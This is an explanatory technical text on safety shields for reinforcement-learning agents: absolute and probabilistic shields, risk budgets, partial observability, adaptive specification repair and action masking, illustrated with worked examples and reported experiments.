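The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody drew water, so a tank at 94 litres could reach its limit. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank before the valve is allowed to open again.

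### Working backwards from the bad states

The algorithm that finds the winning region marks states as doomed:

1. Mark every error state.
2. In each unmarked state, cross out every action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region, and the actions that remain in each of these states form its safe action set. The algorithm always stops, because each round except the last marks at least one more state. A result that another round would not change is called a fixed point.

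Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the same computation in terms of the states that survive. They start with a set S of candidate states and repeatedly remove those outside

CPre(S) = { s : some action in s has all its outcomes in S }.

Computing CPre once takes time proportional to the number of transitions, and in the worst case there are as many rounds as states. A program can avoid rescanning everything by storing the number of remaining actions for each state and, when it marks a state, following the transitions into that state backwards. It then handles each transition only once, so the total time is linear in the size of the graph, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes. A world with 500 states, 4 actions and 3 possible outcomes per action has 6,000 transitions, which a computer can process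 almost instantly.

The difficulty is the number of states, which can double with every yes-or-no fact in the model. Twenty such facts can multiply it by about a million. Designers reduce the model by leaving out facts that don't affect safety, such as the position of the goal. According to the same overview, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

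### Braking before a wall

A car is at distance d from a wall and has a speed v from 0 to 3. Each action changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1 within that range, and then d falls by the new speed. The car crashes if d drops below 0.

| Round | Newly doomed states (d, v) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | the car crashes on the next step even if it brakes |
| 2 | (2, 3) | braking leads to (0, 2), and holding speed crashes |
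| 3 | none | |

All other states with d ≥ 0 are safe. A car at speed v can stop in time if d is at least v(v − 1)/2, which is 0, 1 and 3 for speeds 1, 2 and 3.

The safe action sets at speed 2 are:

| Distance | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 or 2 | brake |
| 3 to 5 | brake, hold |
| 6 or more | brake, hold, accelerate |

At (5, 2), accelerating takes the car to (2, 3). It can then brake to (0, 2), but when it brakes again it hits the wall. The shield therefore has to block the acceleration, even though the crash comes two steps later. A check that only looked for an immediate crash would allow it, since the car would still be 2 units from the wall.

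Every action in this version has a single outcome, so the opponent has no choices. Suppose instead that braking can fail and leave the speed unchanged. If the model allows any number of failures, the opponent can make the brakes fail every time, so every state with a positive speed is doomed and the shield would never let a parked car start moving.

If the model allows at most one brake failure per trip, the state needs one extra bit to record whether the failure has happened. The minimum distances for speeds 1, 2 and 3 then rise from 0, 1 and 3 to 1, 3 and 6, and the car can drive again. Neither calculation depends on how often the brakes fail.

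### What the shield guarantees

If the abstraction is correct and the agent starts in the winning region, it never reaches a bad state. The winning region contains no bad states, every state in it has at least one safe action, and every outcome of a safe action is also in the region. By induction, the agent stays there forever. This holds whether or not the agent is trained, because the argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the safe actions.

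The shield also never interferes with a policy that is safe against everything the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that the shield blocks an action only if the opponent can then force a violation within finitely many steps. They construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which each of the opponent's moves has a positive probability. In that MDP, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does later. The shield's information is consistent with this MDP being the real environment, so the shield has to block the action.

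Corsi and colleagues add that there is only one most permissive set of permissions. If two controllers each keep the agent safe, a controller that permits everything either of them permits is also safe, so the designer can keep merging safe controllers until there are no more permissions to add. This generally doesn't work for rules that require the agent to eventually achieve something, because merging two controllers can combine their detours into an endless loop.

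In the crossing example, the shield blocks *short* at every crossing, so the agent always goes long. The shield would block *short* even if the fall probability were one in a billion instead of 0.1.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on a desktop computer, beginning with two grid worlds. A robot with a table of Q-values had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On a 9 × 9 grid, it had to avoid hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On a 15 × 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and another moving robot. The shield took 2 seconds to compute for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second.

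Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and shielded robots tended to learn faster. Replacing the shield with large penalties for unsafe actions worked poorly on the smaller grid, where the robot never reached the maximum reward. On the larger grid, though, most shielded versions settled on a suboptimal path. The one that found the best path let the robot rank three actions, executed the highest-ranked safe one, and did not penalise corrections.

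In the next task, a car had to drive clockwise around a block on a map of 480 × 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and turned by at most 7.5 degrees, and a small neural network chose among eight headings. The shield's only input was which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

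*Seaquest* is an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations and did not change learning performance.

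For the water tank, the shield took less than a second to compute. Agents found an optimal policy both with and without the shield, but the shielded agents found one much sooner.

The lack of violations is unsurprising because the proof guarantees it for a correct model. The faster learning is more informative, although the paper plots the gain without quantifying it. Part of the gain must come from knowledge that the unshielded agents lacked, such as the shield's exact model of the grid worlds.

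*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* later reported the same pattern over five runs. A delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, modelled as actively trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took, though the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward.

### When the model is wrong

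Both guarantees depend on the abstraction. If the model leaves out brake failures, the shield will let the car drive at distances from which a single failure causes a crash, and nothing will warn the designer beforehand.

Designers usually build the shield from a conservative abstraction of the environment, which includes every outcome that might be possible. This is easier than building an accurate model because the designer doesn't need the probabilities. If the only rule is to avoid bad states, including outcomes that never occur cannot make the shield unsafe.

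A coarse model can make the shield overcautious. Suppose the car's model records distances only in pairs (0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and so on). At speed 2 and a distance of 6 or 7, accelerating to speed 3 leaves a distance of 3 or 4. The model has to treat the pair 2–3 at speed 3 as doomed, because the true distance could be 2. The shield therefore blocks acceleration until the distance is 8, even though the exact model shows that accelerating is safe from 6.

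Corsi and colleagues face this problem with a robot that moves through continuous space, which they divide into grid cells. They can guarantee that the shield is maximally permissive only for the grid model, not for the robot itself. Smaller cells reduce the loss of permissiveness, but the shield then takes longer to compute.

### When the agent cannot see its state

A shield needs the agent's current state to look up the safe actions. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, replace the state with the belief support, the set of all states the agent could be in given its past actions and observations. After an action a and an observation z, the new belief support contains every state that a can reach from a state in the old one and where z can be observed. They then solve the game for belief supports. An action is safe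 if every belief support that could follow it is winning.

Suppose the car's sensor can't distinguish distances of 5 and 6. At speed 2, the shield blocks acceleration because the distance may be 5. But if the distance was known to be 8 one step earlier and the car held its speed, the distance must now be 6, and the shield can allow acceleration.

When an agent cannot fully observe its state, the shield has to consider all the states the agent might be in together, not each one separately. For example, suppose a room has a trap on either the left or the right, and the agent must leave by one side but cannot see the trap. Each of the two states has a safe action, but no action is safe in both. The agent must therefore stay out of the room, even though entering would be safe if it knew where the trap was.

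In the experiments, unshielded agents made unsafe choices even when they received the belief support as an extra input, and some still did so after training. Shielded agents were safe throughout and could learn considerably faster. They also stayed safe when the shield was phased out after training, but this was only observed in the agents tested, because the safety proof doesn't apply without the shield.

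The game can be very large, since n states can give up to 2^n − 1 belief supports, and finding a winning policy takes exponential time in general. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the environment into parts and compute a shield for each in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*. A grid of 64 squares has about 1.8 × 10^19 belief supports, while a quarter of it has only 65,535, although each part must also include the neighbouring squares that the agent can move into. They report that this keeps agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods can handle.

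### When the rule changes

A robot in unfamiliar terrain discovers obstacles as it goes, so the set of bad states keeps changing. Computing a new shield each time may take too long. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles is impractical, because a field of view with 400 grid cells has 2^400 arrangements.

Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per cell in advance, on the assumption that only this cell contains an obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program combines the corresponding shields in two steps:

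1. In each state, keep only the actions that all these shields permit.
2. Run the backward algorithm on what remains, to remove states that have lost all their actions and actions that could lead to them.

The second step is necessary because rules that the agent can obey separately may conflict. Suppose the braking car must also never stand still. At (0, 1), the car must brake to avoid the wall, but the new rule forbids braking, so no action is left. The backward algorithm then removes (1, 1), from which the car can only hold its speed and reach (0, 1). It continues until no states remain, because a car heading for a wall cannot obey both rules.

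The robot also has a limited view, so an obstacle may lie just outside it. The shield therefore treats everything beyond the visible area as a wall. A newly computed shield replaces the old one only if its winning region includes the robot's state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot always has a safe action under this scheme, provided that the obstacles don't move.

The experiment used a simulated robot with 5 forward speeds and 17 turning rates. Preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. The experiment then covered 70 random navigation problems for each grid size. The combined shields were almost always faster to compute than new ones, up to five times faster on the finest grid.

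Each update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. The robot's model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so at the slower end a real robot would have to wait for its shield to update. In some simulations, the robot also got permanently stuck.

### Staying safe and still finishing the task

A car that never moves satisfies G(d ≥ 0), so a shield for that rule need not keep the agent out of places where it is safe but can never finish its task. Carr, Junges and colleagues therefore use reach-avoid rules, which also require the agent to reach a goal with probability one. Their shield blocks actions that lead to dead ends. It can't force the agent to go to the goal, but an agent that keeps trying every permitted action with positive probability will eventually get there. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes. The proof also requires a model with exactly the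 right transitions, because a transition that can't actually happen could make a dead end appear to have an exit.

No shield can exist if the agent starts outside the winning region. If the agent leaves the region during operation because the model was wrong, the designer needs a fallback, such as braking or landing. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) proposes repairing the model and the rule at that moment. Its specifications use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that separates assumptions about the environment from guarantees the agent must meet. Both can include conditions that must recur forever. Computing a controller takes polynomial time for GR(1), compared with doubly exponential time for full LTL.

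Their main example is a mine pump with two guarantees. The pump must run after high water and must be off after methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other, and the original shield has no valid action. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent.
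2. A program that learns logical rules weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A solver checks whether the agent can still meet all its guarantees. If it can, the solver computes a new shield.
4. If it cannot, the solver finds a strategy by which the environment defeats the agent. The learning program uses this strategy to weaken the guarantees until the agent can win, and the solver computes a new shield.

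For the mine pump, the repaired guarantee only requires pumping when the water is high and there is no methane. The methane rule is unchanged because the researchers consider pumping in methane the greater danger.

A small Q-network was trained for 200,000 steps while the assumption held, then tested where high water and methane could coincide. Results for the learning agents are averages over ten runs. PPO is a common method that improves a policy in small steps.

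| Agent | Episodes obeying the repaired rules, training | Same, test | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Q-network, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Q-network, fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Q-network, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 100% | 1% | −691 |

The fixed shield let the agent's own choice through whenever the shield had no valid action. The agent still spent about 99% of its time in the winning region, but every test episode contained a violation. The adaptive shield avoided this with little or no loss of reward, since the 18-point difference is within the variation between runs. It also got much more reward than the fixed controller, which followed the rules but was not trying to save energy.

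In *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen began to fall twice as fast as in the shield's model. PPO then failed in every test episode with the original shield but never ran out of oxygen with the adaptive one. It earned 59 on average with the adaptive shield, compared with 76 with a shield that had the correct model from the start, while CPO earned about 20. Results varied too much across the five runs to tell whether the difference between 59 and 76 was real.

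The repair achieved this partly by deleting the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of the four levels. At the faster rate, the submarine could no longer reach those divers and return in time. Georgescu and colleagues count an episode as successful if the oxygen lasts, so the deleted goals don't affect the success rate. The program records every change it makes, so an engineer can check afterwards which guarantees it removed.

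The soundness theorem for the repair guarantees that the new specification fits what has happened and that the agent can meet it from then on, but not that the new specification keeps the original safety rule. For example, if the braking car's shield assumes that brakes never fail and the first failure occurs at (1, 2), the car keeps its speed of 2 and hits the wall on that same step, before the monitor can report the failure.

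## Shields that allow a small probability of harm

An absolute shield blocks every action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely that is. When outcomes are random, this can rule out almost every action. The car from the previous section could never start moving if its brakes might fail any number of times. But suppose each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the speed unchanged. If the car starts five units from the wall and then brakes, it crashes only if the brakes fail five times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

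A probabilistic shield permits actions that carry some risk of harm, but tries to keep the total probability of reaching a bad state within a threshold. This is harder than banning those actions, because a shield can enforce a ban by checking one action at a time, while the threshold applies across all the ways an episode could go.

### Minimal risk

The minimal risk m(s) is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 in a bad state, and in every other state it satisfies:

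m(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

The sum for a single action, written m(s, a) below, is the risk of taking that action and then behaving as safely as possible.

Value iteration computes these numbers by repetition. The program sets m to 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, recalculates every other state from the current values, and repeats until the values hardly change. For the car with unreliable brakes, it arrives at these minimal risks:

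| Distance to the wall | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |

At distance 1 and speed 2, for example, the brakes work 90% of the time and bring the car to distance 0 at speed 1, where the risk is 0.1. If they fail, the car crashes. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19.

After n rounds, the values are the lowest probabilities of reaching a bad state within n steps. They approach the minimal risk from below, so stopping early underestimates it. At distance 2 and speed 1, the value is still 0 after two rounds, because a crash takes three brake failures. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. They use interval iteration, which runs a second calculation downwards from 1 and stops when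 the two results are close enough.

Before the downward calculation, the program assigns a risk of zero to every state from which the agent can certainly avoid harm. Otherwise, the value for a parked car that stays parked would remain at 1 forever, because the car always returns to the same state.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, permit an action if its risk is not too many times larger than the minimal risk:

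δ · m(s, a) ≤ m(s)

The tolerance δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at 0.5 it permits up to twice the minimal risk, and at 0 it permits everything. The safest action is always permitted, so the agent always has at least one option. A fixed limit could leave it with none in a state where every action is dangerous. The drawback is that the shield becomes more lenient as the danger grows. With δ = 0.5 and a minimal risk of 0.5, it permits an action that is certain to fail.

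The shield was tested on *Pac-Man*, where the agent collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield's model leaves out the dots, which reduces the number of states for one maze from about 10^50 to about 10^12. The model's probabilities for the ghosts' moves come from observing the ghosts in small mazes. The shield calculates risk over only 10 steps, because over an unlimited run the probability of a violation is often 1 and errors in the model accumulate.

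The next table gives averages over 300 training episodes for a Q-learning agent.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Score, no shield | Score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

With three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the agent from being surrounded. Computing the shield took about 10 minutes for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest. In a second task, a forklift had to avoid other vehicles in a warehouse. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the forklift's success rate during training from 16% to 71%.

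These are large improvements, but the shield does not limit the total risk. The value m(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action, yet the shield may permit another risky action on the next step. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the safety rule with high probability. They consider a stricter test based on the worst possible behaviour after the action, with a fixed limit. This test would give a guarantee but could leave the agent with no permitted action.

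### Computing risk while the agent moves

Calculating the risk of every action in every state in advance takes too much time and memory in large environments. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it during operation instead. Their method suits agents with time between decisions, such as a robot that has nothing to decide until it reaches the end of a corridor:

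1. When the robot leaves one crossing, list the situations it could face at the next one, including every position the other robots could have reached by then.
2. For each situation and each available action, build a small MDP that covers the next k steps.
3. Calculate the lowest probability of breaking the safety rule within those k steps.
4. When the robot arrives, look up the actual situation and block the actions whose risk is too far above the lowest available.

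The method was demonstrated on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. It analyses only situations that the agent can reach soon, so it can also work in changing environments. However, its computing time has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait if the calculation is late.

A short horizon can also miss a danger. When the car with perfect brakes accelerates from speed 2 at five units from the wall, a two-step calculation gives a risk of zero because the unavoidable crash happens on the third step. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decisions, which makes such misses less likely but does not rule them out.

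### Tolerances on the two crossings

Version B of the crossing has a threshold of 0.10 for the whole episode. The minimal risk is zero at both crossings because the agent can always choose *long*, while *short* has a risk of 0.1. The multiplicative rule therefore allows *short* only if 0.1δ ≤ 0, so it blocks *short* for every δ above zero.

An additive tolerance avoids this problem by permitting an action if m(s, a) − m(s) is at most a fixed amount. But this difference is the same for *short* at both crossings, so the rule either blocks *short* at both or permits it at both.

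| Shield | What a reward-seeking agent does | Expected reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | long, then long | 8 | 0 |
| Multiplicative, any δ above 0 | long, then long | 8 | 0 |
| Additive, tolerance below 0.1 | long, then long | 8 | 0 |
| Additive, tolerance of 0.1 | short, then short | 19 | 0.19 |
| Best policy within the threshold | long, then short | 14 | 0.10 |

No value of the tolerance gives the result in the last row. A shield that permits *short* only once has to track whether the agent has already used it.

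### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

An absolute shield keeps every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can do both in general when the allowed probability of harm is strictly between 0 and 1. This holds even for shields that remember the whole history, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions.

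The proof uses only five states. An agent starts in a hallway and enters the left or the right room with probability 0.5 each. Both rooms have a safe action, which leads to a harmless final state, and a dangerous action, which always leads to the bad state. A policy that takes the dangerous action only in the left room or only in the right room meets the risk threshold of 0.5. A policy that takes it in both rooms has a risk of 1.

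Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the dangerous action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the safe policy that takes the dangerous action only in the left room. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the dangerous action in the right room, since the agent might be following the policy with a risk of 1. The shield then interferes with the policy that takes the dangerous action only in the right room.

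This dilemma arises because the shield observes one room per episode, while the risk depends on what the agent would have done in the other. Changing the probabilities of the first step extends the proof to other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.10, the agent could enter each room with probability 0.05, go straight to the bad state with probability 0.05 and otherwise finish safely. The dangerous action is then acceptable in one room but not in both.

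### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths it does not observe. Heck and colleagues define two shields that make opposite assumptions. Both need a running total over the steps of the current episode, up to and including the choice that the agent is proposing:

- incurred risk = Σ_k Pr(h_k) · ( m(s_k, d_k) − m(s_k) )
- incurred safety = Σ_k Pr(h_k) · ( M(s_k) − M(s_k, d_k) )

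Here d_k is the agent's choice at step k, which may be a random mixture of actions, and Pr(h_k) is the probability of the path that led to that step. M is the maximal risk, the highest probability of reaching a bad state under any policy. M(s, d) and m(s, d) are the maximal and minimal risks after the choice d.

The optimistic shield permits a choice if:

incurred risk ≤ threshold − m(start)

It treats every other path as though the agent would behave as safely as possible there. The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on the other paths and permits a choice if:

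incurred safety ≥ M(start) − threshold

If a choice fails the test, either shield restricts the agent to the actions with minimal risk.

Suppose an agent always proposes *short* in Version B. Under the optimistic shield, the incurred risk is 0.1 at the first crossing, which is just within the limit. At the second crossing, *short* would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the total to 0.19, so the shield replaces it with *long*. The agent earns 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6 with a risk of 0.10.

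The maximal risk at the start is 0.19, so the pessimistic shield requires an incurred safety of 0.09. Going short at the first crossing contributes nothing to incurred safety, so the shield makes the agent go long, which lowers the maximal risk to 0.10 and contributes exactly 0.09. The shield then permits going short at the second crossing, and the agent earns 14, again with a risk of 0.10.

The pessimistic shield reaches the optimum here by coincidence. It permits a risk only after a cautious choice, and in Version B the risk is worth more at the second crossing. If *short* earned 12 at the first crossing, the optimistic shield would lead to a reward of 15.6 and the pessimistic one to 14.

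The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the threshold and changes a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy's choices, but it guarantees only that the choices along each individual path are consistent with some safe policy. In the two-room example, the optimistic shield allows the dangerous action in both rooms, for a total risk of 1, while the pessimistic shield blocks it in both.

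The optimistic shield can fail on Version B too if the agent randomises. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first crossing and always goes short at the second. The incurred risk ends at 0.095 if it went short first and at 0.10 if it went long first. The shield permits every choice, but the agent falls in 14.5% of episodes.

### Saturated shields

A safe shield can be less strict than the pessimistic one. In the two-room example, it could permit the dangerous action on only one side, or permit it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if permitting any additional policy would make it unsafe. They prove that one always exists. There are usually many, and none of them permits everything the others do.

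To choose among them, they use a record of what the agent has proposed. Each entry contains a history and the choice that the agent wanted to make after it. The offline construction works as follows:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the actions with minimal risk.
2. Take the next entry and provisionally permit its choice, together with the choices that led up to it.
3. Calculate the highest risk that any policy could have under the enlarged shield. This calculation works backwards through the recorded histories and uses the minimal risk everywhere else.
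4. Keep the entry if this risk is within the threshold, and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2.

The shield is safe at every stage of its construction, because step 3 evaluates the worst policy that the shield would permit. The finished shield makes the same decisions on the recorded entries as some saturated shield. The order of the entries matters, because permitting a useless risk early in the record can leave too little of the allowed probability of harm for a valuable risk later.

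The online construction needs no record in advance. After each episode, it adds the agent's proposals to the record and uses the enlarged shield in the next episode. In Version B, the agent that always proposes *short* is made to go long twice by the shield in its first episode, and it earns 8. The record then contains *short* at the first crossing and *short* at the second crossing after going long. The shield can accept both entries, because no episode can include both and each has a risk of 0.10.

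In the second episode, the agent therefore goes short at the first crossing and has to go long at the second. The shield rejects its new proposal to go short twice, which would have a risk of 0.19, and the agent earns 13.6 from then on. It could earn 14 under the same shield by going long first. The learning algorithm, not the shield, has to find the best use of the permitted risk.

The shield must not accept new entries in the middle of an episode. If it did, then in the two-room example it would accept the dangerous action in whichever room the agent had just entered, and the first episode would have a risk of 1.

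Heck and colleagues also built memoryless shields, whose decisions depend only on the current state. If such a shield permits an action after one history, it permits that action after every history that ends in the same state, so it needs less data and often less memory. In Version B, however, a memoryless shield can permit *short* at only one of the two crossings, because its decisions can't depend on which way the agent went before.

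### How the shields compare

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit (15 states), a power-management problem (797 states), and a small and a large drone-delivery task (1,859 and about 87,000 states). On each model, they ran a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe choices, and a random agent that chose uniformly. They tested each agent at three thresholds, giving 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold. The offline shields used a record of one million steps.

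Every model has a policy that is certain to avoid the bad states, so the multiplicative shield permitted no risky choice at any tolerance. The pessimistic shield permitted almost nothing that the absolute shield did not. The optimistic shield permitted almost everything in most cases, and the risk often exceeded the threshold. For the random agent in the large drone task, the risk was about 0.78 at each of the three thresholds.

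The following table shows some of the other results. Each cell gives the risk and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted in the first 50 steps.

| Task and agent | Threshold | Risk, no shield | Absolute | Additive | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0, 2% |
| Corridor, greedy | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% |
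| Small drone, greedy | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Small drone, random | 0.20 | 0.962 | 0, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0, 72% |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

The additive shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations, and in several others it acted exactly like an absolute shield. It sometimes did better than the offline shield, as in the last two rows, but a designer could not have relied on that without calculating the agent's risk separately.

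The offline shield stayed within the threshold every time, as the proof guarantees. In 9 of the 36 combinations, it permitted no larger share of choices than the absolute shield. These included the random agent in the small drone task and the timid agent in the power-management problem, at all three thresholds. In the drone task, this is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a long history, so permissions for particular histories are rarely useful. The memoryless shield avoids this problem, and at the threshold of 0.20 it permitted 81% of that agent's choices with a risk of 0.027. For the greedy agent in the large drone task, however, the memoryless shield permitted only 16% of choices, no more than the absolute shield.

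The online shield was usually only slightly stricter than the offline one. The difference was largest for the greedy agent in the small drone task, where the online shield permitted 54% of choices at the threshold of 0.20 and the offline shield permitted 66%.

For the greedy agent at that threshold, an absolute shield processed between 2,200 and 2,900 choices per second, with simulation time included. The offline shield processed 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800. Long episodes slowed the online shield further. In the small drone task, its speed dropped from 2,200 choices per second with 10 steps per episode to 300 with 200 steps.

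The absolute shield added at most 11 megabytes of memory, while the shields built from records added between 27 and 432. The number of states had little effect on these amounts. The online shield needed 432 megabytes for the small drone task and 99 for the large one, because its memory use depends on how many different histories it has to store.

These experiments measured risk and permissions, so they do not show how much more reward an agent would earn. They also assumed an exact model of the transition probabilities.

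### Letting the agent divide its risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the remaining risk part of the agent's state. The agent starts with a budget q equal to the threshold. At each step it chooses an action and also assigns a budget q′(s′) to every state that could come next, subject to two conditions:

- Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q
- q′(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every next state s′

The average of the new budgets cannot exceed the old budget, and no state can receive less than its minimal risk m. A bad state has a minimal risk of 1, so the full probability of reaching it counts against the old budget. In practice, the upper bound from interval iteration replaces m.

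In Version B, the agent starts with a budget of 0.10. If it goes short first, the possible fall uses 0.1 × 1, which is the whole budget, so it must go long at the second crossing. If it goes long first, it keeps the 0.10 and can go short at the second crossing. Both plans are available, so an ordinary learning algorithm can try them and find that going long first and short second earns 14.

If no single action fits the budget exactly, the agent can choose a mixture of two. In Version A, with a budget of 0.05, it can choose either *long* or an equal mixture of *long* and *short*. The mixture is the optimal policy from the linear program.

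The method keeps every safe policy available and excludes every unsafe one. The impossibility theorem rules this out for shields in the sense of Heck and colleagues, which receive no advance declaration of the agent's intentions. In this method, the agent has to make one. In the two-room example, it must assign a budget to each room while it is still in the hallway. It can give 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it cannot give 1 to both.

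Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules reaches a bad state with probability at most equal to the threshold. They show by induction on the number of steps that the risk from any state never exceeds the budget held there. This guarantee does not depend on how well the agent has learned, so it also holds during training. If the minimal risks are exact, the best policy under the rules is also the best of all policies within the threshold, including those with memory. If they are upper bounds, its reward approaches this optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

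Adding budgets makes the learning problem much harder. A budget can be any number between the minimal risk and 1, so the state space becomes continuous and no longer fits in a table. The number of possible actions grows even faster. If a designer rounded budgets to tenths to keep the table finite, each state would have 11 possible budgets. For an action with four possible next states, the agent would then have up to 11^4 = 14,641 ways to divide its budget, before excluding those that break the rules. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead train a neural network with PPO and encode the action so that the network can output the budgets and the two actions to mix.

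They tested it on six tasks with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05. Five had between 81 and 900 states: a media-streaming problem, two grids with bombs and two grids with a bridge over lava. The sixth was a *Pac-Man* game with one ghost, where the safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in every task. In the four grid tasks, it reached the maximum reward of 1 or came very close.

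The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and considerably more slowly in the bridge tasks, where the unshielded agent went straight through the lava. CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier learned to satisfy the constraint but earned much less reward. With the threshold relaxed to 0.5, CPO found the optimal policy in two of the tasks, though still more slowly than the shielded agent.

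The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it had access to the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while CPO and the Lagrangian method had to learn about danger from experience. The grid tasks are also a weak test of how well an agent can divide a budget, because an agent could earn a nearly perfect reward with almost no risk. In media streaming, reward and safety did conflict. The agent improved during training on that task, but the researchers do not report how close it came to the optimum.

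All of these guarantees depend on correct transition probabilities, unlike those of an absolute shield. If the estimated chance of a fall is too low, a probabilistic shield will permit too much risk. *ProSh* (2025) extends the risk budget to agents without a known model, where the two conditions hold only approximately. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model for the shield.

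## How blocking an action changes what the agent learns

An agent learns from the results of its actions, so a shield that changes which actions are executed also changes the data the agent learns from. Even when the safe actions in each state are known, the designer still has to decide whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses, and which action the learning update should credit when the shield overrides the agent.

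### Masking the policy

Masking restricts the agent before it chooses. Suppose a policy network outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three actions, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To remove the first action, the program overwrites its logit with a large negative number, such as −10^8, before applying the softmax. The first probability becomes zero, and the other two become 0.731 and 0.269. Their ratio stays the same because masking divides both by their sum of 0.335. If the mask permits no action, that sum is zero. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a default policy in such states.

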